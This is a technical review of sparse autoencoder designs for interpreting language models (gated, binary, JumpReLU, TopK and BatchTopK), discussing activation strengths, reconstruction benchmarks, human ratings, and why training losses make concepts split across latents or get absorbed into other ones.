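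One way to handle noisy weak activations is to ignore them. A participant in the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggested pretending that the SAE has a gate that opens only at about 50% of a latent's maximum activation. The suggestion was prompted by the worry that later parts of the model might still use the weaker activations. Suppose a later feature adds the Golden Gate latent to one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the strong bridge activations can explain that feature's behaviour on texts about the bridge, but not its behaviour when both inputs are weak. A trained gated SAE doesn't follow the 50% rule. The training loss determines its thresholds, which need not fall where a latent starts to match its label.

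### What happens without the strengths

Several projects have rounded the strengths or discarded them altogether, which gives some idea of what they are worth.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, build a discrete layer into the language model itself. At each chosen place in the network, they compare the activation vector with a list of learned vectors called codes, select the k codes that point in the most similar directions, and replace the activation with their unweighted sum, so each code is either fully included or left out. They then continue training the whole model to adapt it to this restriction. The restriction also removes the weak activations through which earlier researchers had worried that neurons could "smuggle" important information.

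The loss in accuracy depends on how many codes the model may use. In one test, the text came from an artificial machine with 100 known states, and the researchers measured how often the model's output followed the machine's rules. The original model's output did so 96.8% of the time. With one code for each attention head (a part that moves information between tokens), the figure was 96.4%. When the researchers also put codebooks on the feedforward layers, it was 63.7% with one code at each place and 95.8% with 128. Many yes-or-no codes can therefore make up for the lack of graded ones.

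Ordinary text was harder. A model with 410 million parameters predicted 50.5% of next tokens correctly on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes for each attention head, it predicted 46.7%, about the same as a model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks. This restriction removes the strengths and also limits the model to eight directions per head, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much removing the strengths alone would matter.

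In a closer comparison, Quirke and colleagues started with TopK SAEs and with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. They made binary versions in which every latent that survives the TopK step has an activation of exactly 1, hoping to get rid of uninterpretable weak activations.

To score the latents, the researchers had a language model write a description of each one and then judge from the description whether the latent had fired on a highlighted token. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones when every latent counted equally. But some binary latents fired extremely often, and these were hard to interpret. In one layer, some fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent in that layer fired on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each latent fired, the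 advantage disappeared and the binary versions often did worse. The binary transcoders' reconstructions also worsened the language model's predictions more than the continuous ones did.

They hypothesise that information normally held in weak activations had moved into the frequent latents. They consider the main result negative and don't recommend binary latents for most purposes. A single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B was more favourable to the binary version, which scored 0.80 against 0.66 even with the frequency weighting. The problem may therefore not be universal, although one run is weak evidence.

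The strengths seem to matter less for detecting a named concept. Quirke and colleagues also trained small classifiers on a few latents at a time. The binary transcoders scored higher than the continuous ones at three of the four layers (66.9% against 60.3% at layer 9, for example) but lower at the earliest layer (64.5% against 69.4%). The paper's text describes the binary versions as worse before a final round of fine-tuning, which doesn't match its table. If strengths mainly expressed confidence that a concept was present, we would expect detectors to do worse without them. The test isn't conclusive, because training with binary activations produces different latents, and a classifier can recover some confidence by counting how many related latents fire.

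The binary step also did not guarantee that a latent would capture a whole concept. One binary latent had a perfect interpretability score and an obvious meaning, words related to searching, yet it stayed off for several instances of those words. The score did not reflect this because the judge's negative examples were chosen at random and seldom contained the word "search".

Replacing graded activations with binary ones can split a concept in a new way. Suppose a concept occurs at strengths 1, 2 and 3. One graded latent can cover all three. Binary latents each add a fixed vector, so an SAE might use one latent that adds one unit of the concept's direction and another that adds two. Strength 3 turns on both, but strength 2 turns on only the two-unit latent. Anyone watching only the one-unit latent would miss the concept whenever it occurs at strength 2.

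Cho and colleagues think something like this happens in their binary autoencoder. Its latents are either 0 or 1, and the training loss penalises entropy (roughly, the amount of information needed to record which latents are on) and correlations between latents. They suggest that it breaks continuous attributes, such as the red, green and blue values of a colour, into several features. They then tried combining bits before the decoder. Two bits give a latent four possible strengths, three bits give eight, and four bits give sixteen. On layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, with the number of decoder directions held constant, the results were:

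| Bits per latent | Possible strengths | Reconstruction error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 |

The number of active features fell by almost half, which Cho and colleagues explain as one graded latent replacing several binary ones. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that graded activations help keep a concept whole, but it is still indirect, because the count could also have fallen for other reasons. It also concerns concepts divided by strength, not gaps such as "starts with S" failing to fire on "short". Activations in a standard SAE are already graded, so a gated SAE has no special advantage here.

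Having some grading seems to matter more than how precise it is, since the second bit brought three quarters of the total reduction in error. According to Quirke and colleagues, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) rounded the activations of trained SAEs much less severely, to 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, in order to store the data efficiently. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) takes activations from SAEs that others have trained and rounds them even later. It pools them over all the tokens of a text, then converts them to 0 or 1 before a simple classifier uses them. The strengths still have some influence, because they help to decide what counts as a 1.

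Cho and colleagues also included a gated SAE among their baselines. Its reconstruction error was higher than the one-bit design's at layers 5 and 9 of Llama 3.2-1B, about equal at layer 11, and lower at layer 14 and in a layer of the 3B model. These results are hard to interpret as evidence about magnitudes. At layer 5, only 17 of the gated SAE's 8,192 latents were active enough to evaluate, which suggests that its training went wrong there.

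### Gates that open partway or at random

One could keep the graded part and make the gate graded too, with a sigmoid that outputs, say, 0.9 for a clear case and 0.4 for a doubtful one.

The first problem with a sigmoid gate is counting active latents, because a sigmoid gets close to zero but never reaches it. Its value is about 0.12 for an input of −2 and 0.007 for an input of −5. Every latent with a positive magnitude therefore contributes something to the reconstruction, and L0 counts them all. Researchers would have to choose a cut-off below which a gate counts as closed. If four latents have gates of 0.9, 0.4, 0.06 and 0.02, a cut-off of 0.5 gives an L0 of 1, a cut-off of 0.1 gives 2, and a cut-off of 0.05 gives 3. Setting the gates below the cut-off to zero would make the count accurate, but it would also change the SAE's reconstruction, because thousands of small contributions can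 add up.

A partly open gate does not automatically measure confidence. The decoder receives only the product of gate and magnitude, so a gate of 0.5 with a magnitude of 4 gives the same reconstruction as a gate of 1 with a magnitude of 2, and the reconstruction error doesn't determine which pair is right. A penalty on the gate would favour small gates with large magnitudes. A gate of 0.01 with a magnitude of 200 gives the same product as a gate of 1 with a magnitude of 2, but incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Standard SAEs fix the length of each direction to prevent a similar way of avoiding the penalty. A hard gate prevents it for gates, because every open gate incurs the same penalty.

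A random gate avoids fractional values because it is either open or shut in each sample. The encoder calculates the probability q that each gate opens. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the q values, which changes smoothly and so provides a gradient for training. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.06 and 0.02, the sum is 1.38.

It's tempting to read q as the model's confidence, but a single latent shows why this can fail. Let the true strength be g and let the magnitude equal g whenever the gate opens. The error is then zero with probability q and g² otherwise. Adding a penalty of λ for each open gate makes the expected loss

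(1 − q)g² + λq

This is linear in q, so its minimum is at q = 1 if g² is greater than λ and at q = 0 if g² is smaller. Training therefore pushes the random gate towards the same hard decision that an L0 penalty produces, which removes any uncertainty about the concept.

Variational methods keep some randomness by penalising departures from a prior probability π. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *SPARLING* (2023), which presents a method for learning extremely sparse representations, mentions an older relative of this idea in which the penalty pulls the activations towards a yes-or-no distribution with a low probability of "yes". If the KL penalty replaces λq in the one-latent case, the minimum is at

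odds of q = odds of π × exp(g²)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. With π at 1%, strengths of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of about 0.03, 0.36 and 0.99. The value of such a gate is the probability that the latent is needed to explain the vector, given a prior and a noise level that the researcher sets. Doubling the weight of the reconstruction error, which amounts to assuming less noise, raises the probability at strength 2 from 0.36 to 0.97, even though the language model and the text are unchanged.

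Quirke and colleagues tried selecting latents with some randomness during training. Their Gumbel-Softmax method adds random noise to the latents' scores and calculates gradients using a smooth approximation of the selection. Because it was unstable with TopK, they divided the latents into k groups and kept the largest in each. This version scored 0.4 to 5 percentage points higher than the ordinary binary transcoders at all four layers of the concept-detection test. Because it added both noise and grouping, either could explain the gain. Grouping also prevents two latents in the same group from firing together, which would be a problem if one stood for "mammal" and the other for "pig".

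The finished latents are still 0 or 1 in this design, as they are in Cho and colleagues' design, which uses a sigmoid's slope to calculate gradients and a hard step to produce the activations. Neither team compares soft and hard gates in the finished SAE or measures whether a soft gate reduces splitting or absorption. A fair comparison would have to set near-closed gates to zero, match the soft and hard designs on L0, and then check how often the main latent for a known concept is inactive when the concept is present.

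## Reconstruction experiments and human ratings

Researchers have mostly judged gated SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and whether people can understand individual latents. Neither test directly measures whether concepts are divided. But follow-up experiments on reconstruction help show which part of the gated design produces its advantage, and how much of that advantage comes from more accurate activation strengths.

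### The 2024 benchmark

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated and standard SAEs on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and on two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In GELU-1L they used the neuron activations of the MLP (feedforward) layer. In the larger models they used the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma.

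Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained several SAEs of each design at every site, with different sparsity penalties, to get a curve of loss recovered against L0. Because the gated design takes more compute to train, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents (196,608 against 131,072 at most sites). Extra latents generally improve reconstruction, and the gap between the designs was even wider when they compared SAEs of equal width.

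The gated curve was higher at every site in GELU-1L and Pythia. The paper's main text makes the same claim for Gemma, although an appendix mentions one exception among the MLP and residual-stream sites. These are four of the SAEs from the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in the model's loss | Bias γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.0 | 94.48% | 0.94 | 0.810 |
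| Gated | 15.6 | 97.70% | 0.39 | 0.997 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Standard | 46.4 | 97.95% | 0.35 | 0.874 |

A gated SAE with an L0 of 15.6 recovers 97.70% of the loss, and a standard one needs an L0 of 46.4 to recover 97.95%. This comparison slightly overstates the gated SAE's advantage, because the standard SAE recovers a little more. A gated SAE that matched it exactly would probably have an L0 between 15.6 and 28.0, which is a third to three fifths as many active latents as the standard SAE has. The team reports that gated SAEs need about half the L0 of standard ones at many sites.

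The percentages make all four SAEs look better than they are. An increase of 0.39 in the loss raises perplexity by about 48%, so a model running on the sparser gated SAE's reconstructions predicts text much worse than the original. In the Alignment Forum discussion, Leo Gao of OpenAI objected to using zeroed activations as the reference point, and guessed that GPT-2 would "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss on such a scale. Neel Nanda agreed that the measure was "pretty sketchy", but pointed out that the problem hardly matters for comparing two SAEs at the same site, since the scale divides both increases by the same constant.

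The scale fails completely at one site, the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma. A standard SAE there recovers 121% of the loss with an L0 that rounds to 0.0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing this attention output with its average improved the model's predictions on their text, which differed from Gemma's training text. A higher score at that site therefore doesn't indicate a more faithful reconstruction.

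Training problems also complicate some of the comparisons. SAEs often end up with "dead" latents, which almost never fire, and the standard SAEs in Gemma's layer-6 residual stream had many of them. One recovered 97.9% of the loss at an L0 of 25.4, but only 39% of its latents were alive. A gated SAE at the same site recovered 97.8% at an L0 of 4.3, with 98% alive. Some of that sixfold difference in L0 may be because the standard SAE trained badly. The layer-20 comparison is more trustworthy in this respect because at least 98% of the latents were alive in all four SAEs.

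### Measuring shrinkage

The last column of the table gives γ, the relative reconstruction bias. It answers a simple question: by what factor are the reconstructions too small or too large overall? Formally, γ is the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the real activations:

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)

A γ of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and a γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. The standard SAE with an L0 of 46.4 has a γ of 0.874, so scaling up all its reconstructions by about 14% would improve them. Its gated counterpart has a γ of 0.997, so rescaling would make almost no difference.

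Even an unbiased reconstruction is usually shorter than the original, so comparing the average lengths of x̂ and x would not isolate the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. Suppose x is (4, 3) and the SAE has only one direction, (1, 0). Its best reconstruction is (4, 0), which has length 4 although x has length 5. No rescaling would improve it, and γ is 16/16 = 1. If the L1 penalty shrinks the reconstruction to (3, 0), γ becomes 9/12 = 0.75, and dividing the reconstruction by 0.75 returns it to (4, 0).

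Sam Marks noticed in the forum discussion that the formula in the first version of the paper was wrong, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected it and redrew the graph. The conclusion did not change, because the error disappears as γ approaches 1 and the gated SAEs had γ close to 1.

On GELU-1L, γ stayed close to 1 for the gated SAEs but fell for the standard SAEs as the penalty increased. Pythia showed the same pattern. Gemma's results were less consistent, with a few runs far above 1 in both designs, including a standard SAE at 2.179 and a gated one at 2.56. These reconstructions are much too long, so the L1 penalty can't explain them. That standard SAE had only 9% of its latents alive, which again suggests that training had gone wrong.

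A good γ doesn't guarantee that each latent has the right strength. γ is an average over whole reconstructions, so one latent could be too strong and another too weak. γ also doesn't reflect faint instances that the SAE leaves out. In the one-latent example used earlier, a gated SAE reproduces a strength of 10 exactly and turns a strength of 0.4 into zero. If those are the only two inputs, γ is 100/100 = 1, even though the latent has missed half the instances of its concept.

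### Which parts of the design matter

A gated SAE differs from a standard one in several ways, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed its components one at a time. They ran these tests, called ablations, on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L.

Unfreezing the decoder in the auxiliary term made the results worse, which supports the team's reasoning that the L1 penalty should affect as little of the SAE as possible.

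Removing the scale r_mag, so that the gate and the magnitude can differ only in their biases, made the results slightly worse. Untying the two encoders lets a latent's strength depend on something quite different from its presence. If gated SAEs benefited from this, the untied version should have done better, but its results were also slightly worse.

None of these ablations removes the hard step. A forum participant, Jacob Drori, asked whether one could do without it by keeping the penalised activations and multiplying each by a learned factor. Rohin Shah replied that this resembled a control experiment that the team had already run, only with less flexibility. That control, "rescale and shift", corrects the strengths of a standard SAE after training:

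1. Train a standard SAE with the same number of latents as the gated one.
2. Freeze its encoder and decoder, so that the patterns it detects and the directions it adds can no longer change.
3. Learn a new scale and a new bias for each latent's magnitude.

The resulting SAE has the same architecture as a gated SAE and no longer has shrinkage. It performed only a little better than the standard SAE, and most of the gap to the gated SAE remained. This suggests that accurate strengths are not the main benefit of gating.

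Most of the gated design's advantage must therefore come from learning different encoder patterns and decoder directions during training. This matters for the idea that graded activations keep concepts whole, because the corrected magnitudes are the graded part of the design, and adding them to an existing dictionary (the set of decoder directions) achieves little. Gating could still help keep concepts whole if its new directions happen to match them better, but a reconstruction score doesn't measure that.

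The team also raises an objection that the rescale-and-shift control doesn't address. Standard SAEs produce many very weak activations, each of which adds as much to L0 as a strong one but contributes little to the reconstruction. Deleting activations below some cut-off might lower a standard SAE's L0 with almost no harm to reconstruction, and so close part of the gap. The control learns better activation strengths, but its training doesn't reward it for using fewer latents.

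### Replacing the encoder with an optimiser

An SAE's decoder supplies a dictionary, and its encoder selects which entries to use for each input. To compare the dictionaries alone, Lewis Smith, a co-author of the paper, discarded the encoders and used an optimisation algorithm to select the entries.

The task is to approximate each activation vector as closely as possible with a sum of a limited number of directions, each scaled by a non-negative strength. Finding the best combination among more than 100,000 directions is impractical, so Smith used gradient pursuit, which finds a good one step by step. It adds the direction that best matches the part of the vector not yet reconstructed, adjusts the strengths of the directions chosen so far, and repeats until it reaches the limit. Smith could test a single dictionary at any L0 by changing the limit, without retraining.

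Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best dictionaries of each design were comparable. The best standard dictionary came from an SAE with a training L0 of about 99, and the best gated one came from an SAE with a training L0 of about 20. Both designs can evidently learn good dictionaries, but the standard SAE needed a much weaker sparsity penalty to do so.

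When the optimiser could use only 10 latents, it did better with dictionaries from SAEs with a training L0 of around 100 than with those from SAEs with a training L0 of around 10. This is surprising, because one would expect a dictionary to work best at the sparsity it was trained at. Smith suggests that the result could be partly an artefact, because the many weak activations in standard SAEs inflate their L0. It could equally mean that a strong sparsity penalty damages the dictionary.

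The optimiser test somewhat weakens the claim that gated SAEs learn better decoder directions. They usually do at a given sparsity, but a standard SAE can come close if it uses more latents during training. A gated encoder also came closer than a standard encoder to the optimiser's performance with the same dictionary. The rescale-and-shift control did not remove that difference, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain it. Gating seems most useful for getting a good dictionary and a sparse encoder in the same SAE.

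The optimiser can score better without describing the language model better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' argument that such algorithms may be "too strong". A language model's layers can't run an iterative search, so the model may never use a pattern that only a search can detect. An SAE's simple encoder is closer to what a layer can do. The team considers it an open question whether this makes SAEs more likely to find the model's real features.

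### The blinded rating study

The same researchers then tested whether better reconstruction had made the latents harder for people to understand. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, half from gated SAEs and half from standard ones. The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which design had produced them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues disclose that every rater was an author of the paper or a colleague of one, and had interpreted latents before.

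For each latent, a rater looked for an explanation of its behaviour, especially on the examples that activated it most, and judged whether it was interpretable, answering "Yes" (scored 2), "Maybe" (1) or "No" (0). The analysis compared each gated latent with a standard latent that the same person had rated, from the same model, layer and site, so that a generous rater or an easy layer could not favour either design.

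| Site | Mean advantage of gated latents | 90% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |
| All sites | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |

The overall difference of 0.13 is small, equivalent to the gated latent winning by one step in about one pair out of eight and tying in the rest. The p-value of 0.060 means that a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time if gated latents were no more interpretable than standard ones. The team concludes that gated latents are at least comparable to standard ones, but does not claim that they are better.

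The MLP result is stronger. It remains convincing even after correcting for the three sites the team examined, since three times 0.003 is still under 0.01. But it needs replication, because it comes from a follow-up analysis that also broke the ratings down by layer and by rater. The layer-20 comparison showed a large gain in sparsity in the residual stream, yet the residual stream's gated latents were rated slightly lower, a difference well within the margin of error. Evidently, a large improvement in reconstruction need not make latents easier to interpret.

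Because raters concentrated on the strongest examples, the study provides little evidence about partial activation. Raters could easily give a "Yes" to a latent like the Golden Gate Bridge one, which fits its name only at high activations. They could also give a "Yes" to the "starts with S" latent, since words it misses, such as "short", never appear among its strongest examples.

Ratings may even favour splitting a concept across several latents. If one SAE has a single latent for base64 and another has three, each covering some of the strings, a rater could reasonably call all four interpretable, giving the second SAE three successes and the first only one. Splitting need not hurt an SAE on the reconstruction benchmark either. As long as only one of the three latents fires at a time, L0 is unchanged, and the narrower directions may fit their own cases better.

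### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic's interpretability team compared standard, gated and TopK SAEs in June 2024 and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well, and both were clearly better than standard SAEs at reconstructing activations for a given L0. The team had spent less effort tuning them than tuning its standard SAEs, so tuning is unlikely to explain their advantage. The team also noted that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced TopK SAEs for language models, found a similar result.

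A gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had 4,998 latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, while a standard SAE with an L0 of 38 had only 360. The difference didn't extend to very common latents, since only 8 gated latents fired on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 standard ones. These counts alone can't show whether latents that fire more often cover more of a concept, which would support integrated representations, or fire on more unrelated inputs.

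Members of the team also scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE they came from. They used one five-point scale for how consistently a latent's examples fitted a pattern and another for its complexity, which ranged from a single token to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". The complexity scale could in principle detect some splitting, since the pieces of a broad concept would score low if each responded to a single token. The team found no discernible difference between the SAEs in this small sample.

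The scorers did not see the lowest activations, because gated and TopK SAEs look so different from standard SAEs in that range that the scorers could have told which type they were rating. Leaving out these activations was a sensible way to keep the test blind, but it removed the examples that a study of partial activation would need.

In an automated test of 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A gated SAE and a TopK SAE scored as well as a standard SAE whose reconstructions were much worse. The team warns that gated and TopK latents may be easier to predict because they have fewer weak activations.

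Anthropic had a particular reason to check interpretability, because it had earlier tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations. This improved both L0 and loss recovered but made the latents harder to interpret, and the team abandoned the new penalty. After studying gated and TopK SAEs, the team thought it might have judged the tanh penalty too harshly, at least for large and very sparse SAEs. Still, the episode shows why latents need a separate check even when the reconstruction curve improves.

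Some evidence suggests that these curves predict practical usefulness. The post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* tests how well SAE latents work for editing a model's representations in a sentence-completion task. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and has to answer "Mary". Gated SAEs beat standard ones throughout, and a later update reports that TopK SAEs mostly beat gated ones. Sparsity and loss recovered both correlated with edit quality, sparsity more strongly. However, this is one narrow task, and successful edits may need only the main latents for a concept.

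### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Three months after introducing the gated SAE, much of the same team proposed the JumpReLU SAE as a replacement. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. At any given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs increased the model's loss less than the gated ones did, and they were at least as good as the TopK SAEs and often slightly better.

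The two encoders are equivalent when a gated SAE shares its weights, so this improvement must come from training. The gate's indirect training signal is therefore a plausible source of the gated SAE's remaining disadvantage.

Part of the improvement may come from latents that fire very often. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, and these were generally harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of all latents, or about 80 in an SAE of this size. But a latent that fires on a tenth of tokens can improve reconstruction a lot, much like the very frequent latents in the binary transcoders of Quirke and colleagues. The JumpReLU paper suggests that gated SAEs may already be close to the best reconstruction possible without such latents.

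Its rating study improved on the earlier one by showing raters examples from the whole range of activations. Five raters judged whether each of 405 latents from 81 SAEs was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. The three designs received similar ratings. This is better evidence about weak activations than a study of the strongest examples, but it still covers only inputs on which the latent fires, so a latent could respond to one thing at every strength and still miss a third of the cases without the raters seeing it.

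The automated test in the same paper took activation strengths into account more explicitly. Google's Gemini Flash model received text samples with each latent's activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 10, wrote an explanation of the latent, and then predicted the activations from that explanation. Across 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but correlations varied far more among latents within each design. The test used the same samples to write and check each explanation, so it doesn't measure how well the explanations predict activations on new text.

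TopK SAEs activate the same number of latents on every input, even though some inputs contain much more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE keeps the n × k largest activations across a training batch of n inputs, so one input can use more than k latents while another uses fewer. The number of latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. After training, the SAE processes each input independently, using a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents, whereas gated and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each.

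BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small by every measure. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less at two of the three sparsity levels. An SAE can therefore be closer to the original activations on average and still lose more of the information the model uses to make predictions.

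Bussmann and colleagues did not include a gated SAE, and inferring its rank from the other results would be risky because the experiments used different models and amounts of training. The team also collected no human ratings, but expects BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are similar. None of these comparisons between successor designs measured whether a known concept stayed in one latent, so they don't show how a design's rank on reconstruction relates to its rank on splitting.

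They also criticise the earlier JumpReLU evaluation for comparing SAEs with noticeably different sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE's L0 is hard to set in advance, so that evaluation used the trained SAEs closest to each target. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) repeats the criticism. It applies more to the human ratings, which used SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 or 150, than to the reconstruction curves, which cover a range of L0 values.

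### Later use, and whether a lower L0 is better

By 2025, some research on SAEs for language models compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK and left out gated SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), for instance, trains those two designs on Gemma 2 2B. But Cho and colleagues used a gated SAE as a baseline in 2025, and in 2026 Park and colleagues built their study of neuron images around a modified gated SAE. These examples show that several designs remained in use, but not how common each was.

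*Sparse but Wrong* also gives a reason to be careful with the reconstruction benchmark, which treats a lower L0 as better whenever the loss recovered is the same. In its experiments, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs with a low L0 had decoder directions that overlapped more, and simple classifiers using only a few of their latents detected concepts poorly. Overlap was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The classifiers worked best near the point where overlap starts to rise sharply as L0 falls.

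Those values are well above the L0 of 15.6 in the Gemma-7B example. They come from a different model and different SAE designs, so they don't show that the gated SAE was too sparse. But they suggest that an SAE can describe activations with very few latents because some of those latents mix concepts.

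## What the training loss implies for splitting and absorption

Training moves an SAE towards whatever lowers its loss, so one can work out whether dividing a concept raises or lowers that loss before looking at any trained SAE. If dividing the concept lowers the loss, gating can keep it whole only by changing whatever causes that reduction.

### The argument from graded codes

One graded latent can cover a concept at every strength, while on-off latents may divide the concept between them, as in the earlier example with strengths of 1, 2 and 3.

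Binary codes also differ in how many latents they use. The table compares them for a concept that occurs at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each equally often:

| Code | Latents needed | Average number active | Does one latent fire on every instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graded latent | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One worth 0.5 and one worth 0.25 | 2 | 1.33 | No |
| Three worth 0.25 each, switched on in order | 3 | 2 | Yes |
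| A separate latent for each strength | 3 | 1 | No |

The only binary code here with a latent that fires on every instance of the concept is also the least sparse. The sparsest binary code gives each strength its own latent, which splits the concept completely. A graded latent is as sparse as any of these codes and needs only one direction, so it avoids this conflict. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that fewer features were active when they allowed more strengths per latent.

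This is a good argument for graded latents over binary ones, but not for gated SAEs over standard ones, whose latents are graded too.

Shrinkage might seem to rescue the argument for gates. A standard SAE leaves part of a concept's strength unexplained, and perhaps a second latent with the same direction would fill the gap. But if the two latents output f₁ and f₂, the loss is

(g − f₁ − f₂)² + λ(f₁ + f₂)

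The training loss depends only on the sum of the activations. The best sum is g − λ/2, which one latent would output alone, so adding a second latent does not lower the loss. Shrinkage therefore creates no incentive for a standard SAE to split a concept in this way, so removing shrinkage does not take away such an incentive.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not list reduced splitting among their contributions. They leave to future work whether the two designs differ in other ways in what they tend to learn. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy for splitting and absorption. They describe gated and JumpReLU SAEs as adding learnable thresholds without enforcing any hierarchy among latents.

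The rescale-and-shift control suggested that gated SAEs learn different directions, not just better activation strengths. That would support the stronger claim only if the training loss favored directions that match whole concepts.

### A split that costs nothing

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give a simple formal model of splitting. A parent latent has direction d and activation z. Its children all have the same direction d, and they divide the inputs into parts A₁, A₂ and so on, with no overlap and nothing left out:

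activation of child i = z if the input is in Aᵢ, otherwise 0

The model used to match latents between SAEs also lets us compare the training loss of a parent latent with that of its children. On every input where the parent would fire, exactly one child fires, with the same activation and direction. The reconstruction, L0 and L1 are therefore identical.

Suppose a base64 latent fires on 3% of tokens with an average activation of 2. It adds 0.03 to L0 and 0.06 to L1. If three children with the same average activation fire on 1.8%, 0.9% and 0.3% of tokens, together they add 0.018 + 0.009 + 0.003 = 0.03 to L0 and 0.06 to L1. No term in the standard loss is lower for the unsplit latent. The same is true of the gated loss, if the children's gate pre-activations divide up the parent's in the same way, and of a TopK SAE, which uses one of its k active latents in either case.

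For the children to respond to different inputs, something in the activation vector has to distinguish those inputs, and the SAE usually has to reconstruct that something as well. This can make splitting strictly cheaper. Suppose every mathematical text contains a shared direction with strength 1. Half the texts are algebra and half are geometry, and each subject adds its own perpendicular direction with strength 0.5. With λ = 1 and activations that fit the vectors as closely as possible, the costs for each mathematical text are:

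| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Squared error | L1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for mathematics | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| One for algebra, one for geometry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| One for mathematics, one for each subject's own part | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first row uses the best possible single direction, which lies midway between the two subjects. If the activations can shrink, the losses fall to about 0.94, 0.87 and 1.00, and the split dictionary still has the lowest. It also has the lowest gated loss. At the same λ, its margin over the single latent is even larger under the gated loss, because the single latent's error counts in both reconstruction terms.

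The single latent's only advantage is that it uses fewer dictionary entries, and the loss doesn't penalize the number of entries used. A small SAE may need those entries for other concepts, but a larger SAE has more of them available, which fits the observation that broad latents tend to split as SAEs grow.

### Why absorption is cheaper

Chanin and colleagues analyse absorption with two perpendicular directions of length 1. The first, w₁, represents a general concept, such as "starts with S", and the second, w₂, represents a specific one, such as the word "short". The specific concept never occurs without the general one. In their toy experiment, the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so 20% of inputs contain w₁ alone and 5% contain w₁ + w₂.

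An SAE could learn one latent for each concept, with directions w₁ and w₂. Or it could keep w₁ as the first direction and use (w₁ + w₂)/√2, which combines both concepts, as the second. Dividing by √2 gives this second direction length 1, so its latent has to output √2 to reproduce w₁ + w₂.

| | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on w₁ | 0.20 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
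| Activations on w₁ + w₂ | 0.05 | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

For the separate latents, L1 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. For the absorbed ones, it is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271. Both sets reconstruct every input perfectly.

An ordinary encoder can produce the absorbed activations. Its first row is w₁ − w₂ and its second is √2 w₂, with no biases:

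- On w₁, the first row gives 1 and the second gives 0.
- On w₁ + w₂, the first row gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gives √2.

Subtracting w₂ in the first row switches the general latent off whenever the specific concept is present. The general latent's decoder direction is still w₁, so it looks like a perfect match for the general concept.

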